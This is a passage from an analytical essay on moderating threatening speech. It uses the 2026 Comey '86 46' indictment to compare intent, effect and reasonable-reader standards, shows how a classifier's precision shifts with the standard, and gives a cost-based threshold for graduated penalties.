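A grand jury indicted Comey in April 2026 on two counts of making threats. The indictment refers to how a "reasonable recipient who is familiar with the circumstances" would interpret the post, but it gives no evidence that Comey knowingly made a threat, according to Associated Press' *Comey says seashells post was political speech* (2026). The investigation had lasted 11 months, *Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case* (Roberts, 2026) reports. Investigators kept looking after the indictment and still found no direct evidence that he had ever encountered "86" as slang for killing, according to Lawfare. Prosecutors maintain that the post was a real threat. In September the judge moved the trial to 2027 before ruling on Comey's motions to dismiss, according to Raw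 Story's *Judge punts James Comey trial to 2027 with 'true threat' challenge* (2026).

The "circumstances" in the indictment could favour either side. Comey's lawyers say Amazon sellers had offered more than 200,000 products with the slogan or variations on it, including "86 46" for Joe Biden. A reader who has seen the slogan on T-shirts and mugs will probably take it as a protest, while one who knows only the gangster slang may not.

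A reasonable-reader rule works badly when a code succeeds, because ordinary readers notice nothing. A platform could instead judge a remark as someone who knows the code would, as a Singaporean reader might with "ceca", the trade abbreviation that became a slur. That would catch more hostile speakers, but also people who didn't know what they were repeating. An author's later behavior can help separate the two groups. Someone who keeps using a phrase after learning what it means can no longer claim ignorance. Deleting it is weaker evidence of innocence, since anyone facing an outcry might do that.

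### A flag can be right and wrong at once

The rule determines which of a system's flags count as errors. In these invented cases, the system flags each remark as a threat or abuse.

| Flagged remark | Intent rule | Effect rule | Reasonable-reader rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mock threat scares an unusually anxious friend | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| A newcomer repeats a slur without knowing it is one, and hurts someone | Wrong | Right | Right |
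| A real threat uses a code that only the target understands | Right | Right | Wrong |
| The target laughs off a real threat that most people would take seriously | Right | Wrong | Right |

The same system can therefore have several error rates. Suppose it flags 100 remarks as threats. In 45 the sender meant to cause fear and succeeded, and in 5 the sender meant to cause fear but frightened nobody. Another 30 were jokes that frightened the recipient, and the other 20 were jokes that everyone took as jokes. The system's precision is 50% under an intent rule and 75% under an effect rule, and a company could truthfully publish either figure.

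Each rule also needs a different reference label: the author's account for intent, the recipient's account for effect, and the judgment of a panel who know the setting and can see the thread for the reasonable reader. Giving the system the surrounding conversation may help it apply the intent rule but not the effect rule, because the conversation can show that a threat was a joke without making the recipient any less frightened.

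Some flags are wrong whichever rule applies. Claude Haiku 5.5's flag on the recommendation of an "awesome article" was wrong about the purpose, the likely effect and what a sensible reader would think. A company can't defend such errors by saying that it moderates for impact.

### Should a heavier penalty need better evidence?

A platform can use different rules for different actions. It could put a warning screen over a comment because readers are likely to find it threatening, but require evidence of what the author knew before closing the author's account.

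The reasoning behind this can be made exact. Let p be the chance that the author was at fault, W the harm the penalty does if the author was not, and B the harm it prevents if the author was. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × B. Acting is better when

p > W / (W + B)

The values for removal below are those from the earlier example about asking speakers what they meant. The others are equally invented.

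| Response | W | B | Act when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning screen over an insult | 0.25 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Removing the insult | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Closing the account | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| A counsellor's talk with a pupil about a possible threat | 1 | 9 | 10% |

The decision depends on the ratio of W to B, not only on the penalty's severity, so a great danger can justify a mild response even when the evidence is weak. That would have supported a quick conversation with the Tennessee girl, but not jailing her overnight.

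Graduated penalties also make ambiguity less useful to a hostile speaker. The driver's hint works because the officer needs proof before acting. If a platform can hide a veiled threat on fairly weak evidence, the speaker loses the audience for it, even if they keep their account.

Mild penalties can add up, though. A warning screen on one joke is a nuisance, but people whose dialect the system keeps misreading would find screens over much of what they write. And if a platform closes an account after five removals, each with an independent 20% chance of being a mistake, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five was wrong. The platform would then be imposing its heaviest penalty on evidence it had considered good enough only for a lighter one. To avoid this, it would have to reread the five comments together, with their threads, before closing the account. That review would strengthen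 the case against someone like Counterman, but it might also be the first time anyone noticed that the system kept misreading another person's jokes.
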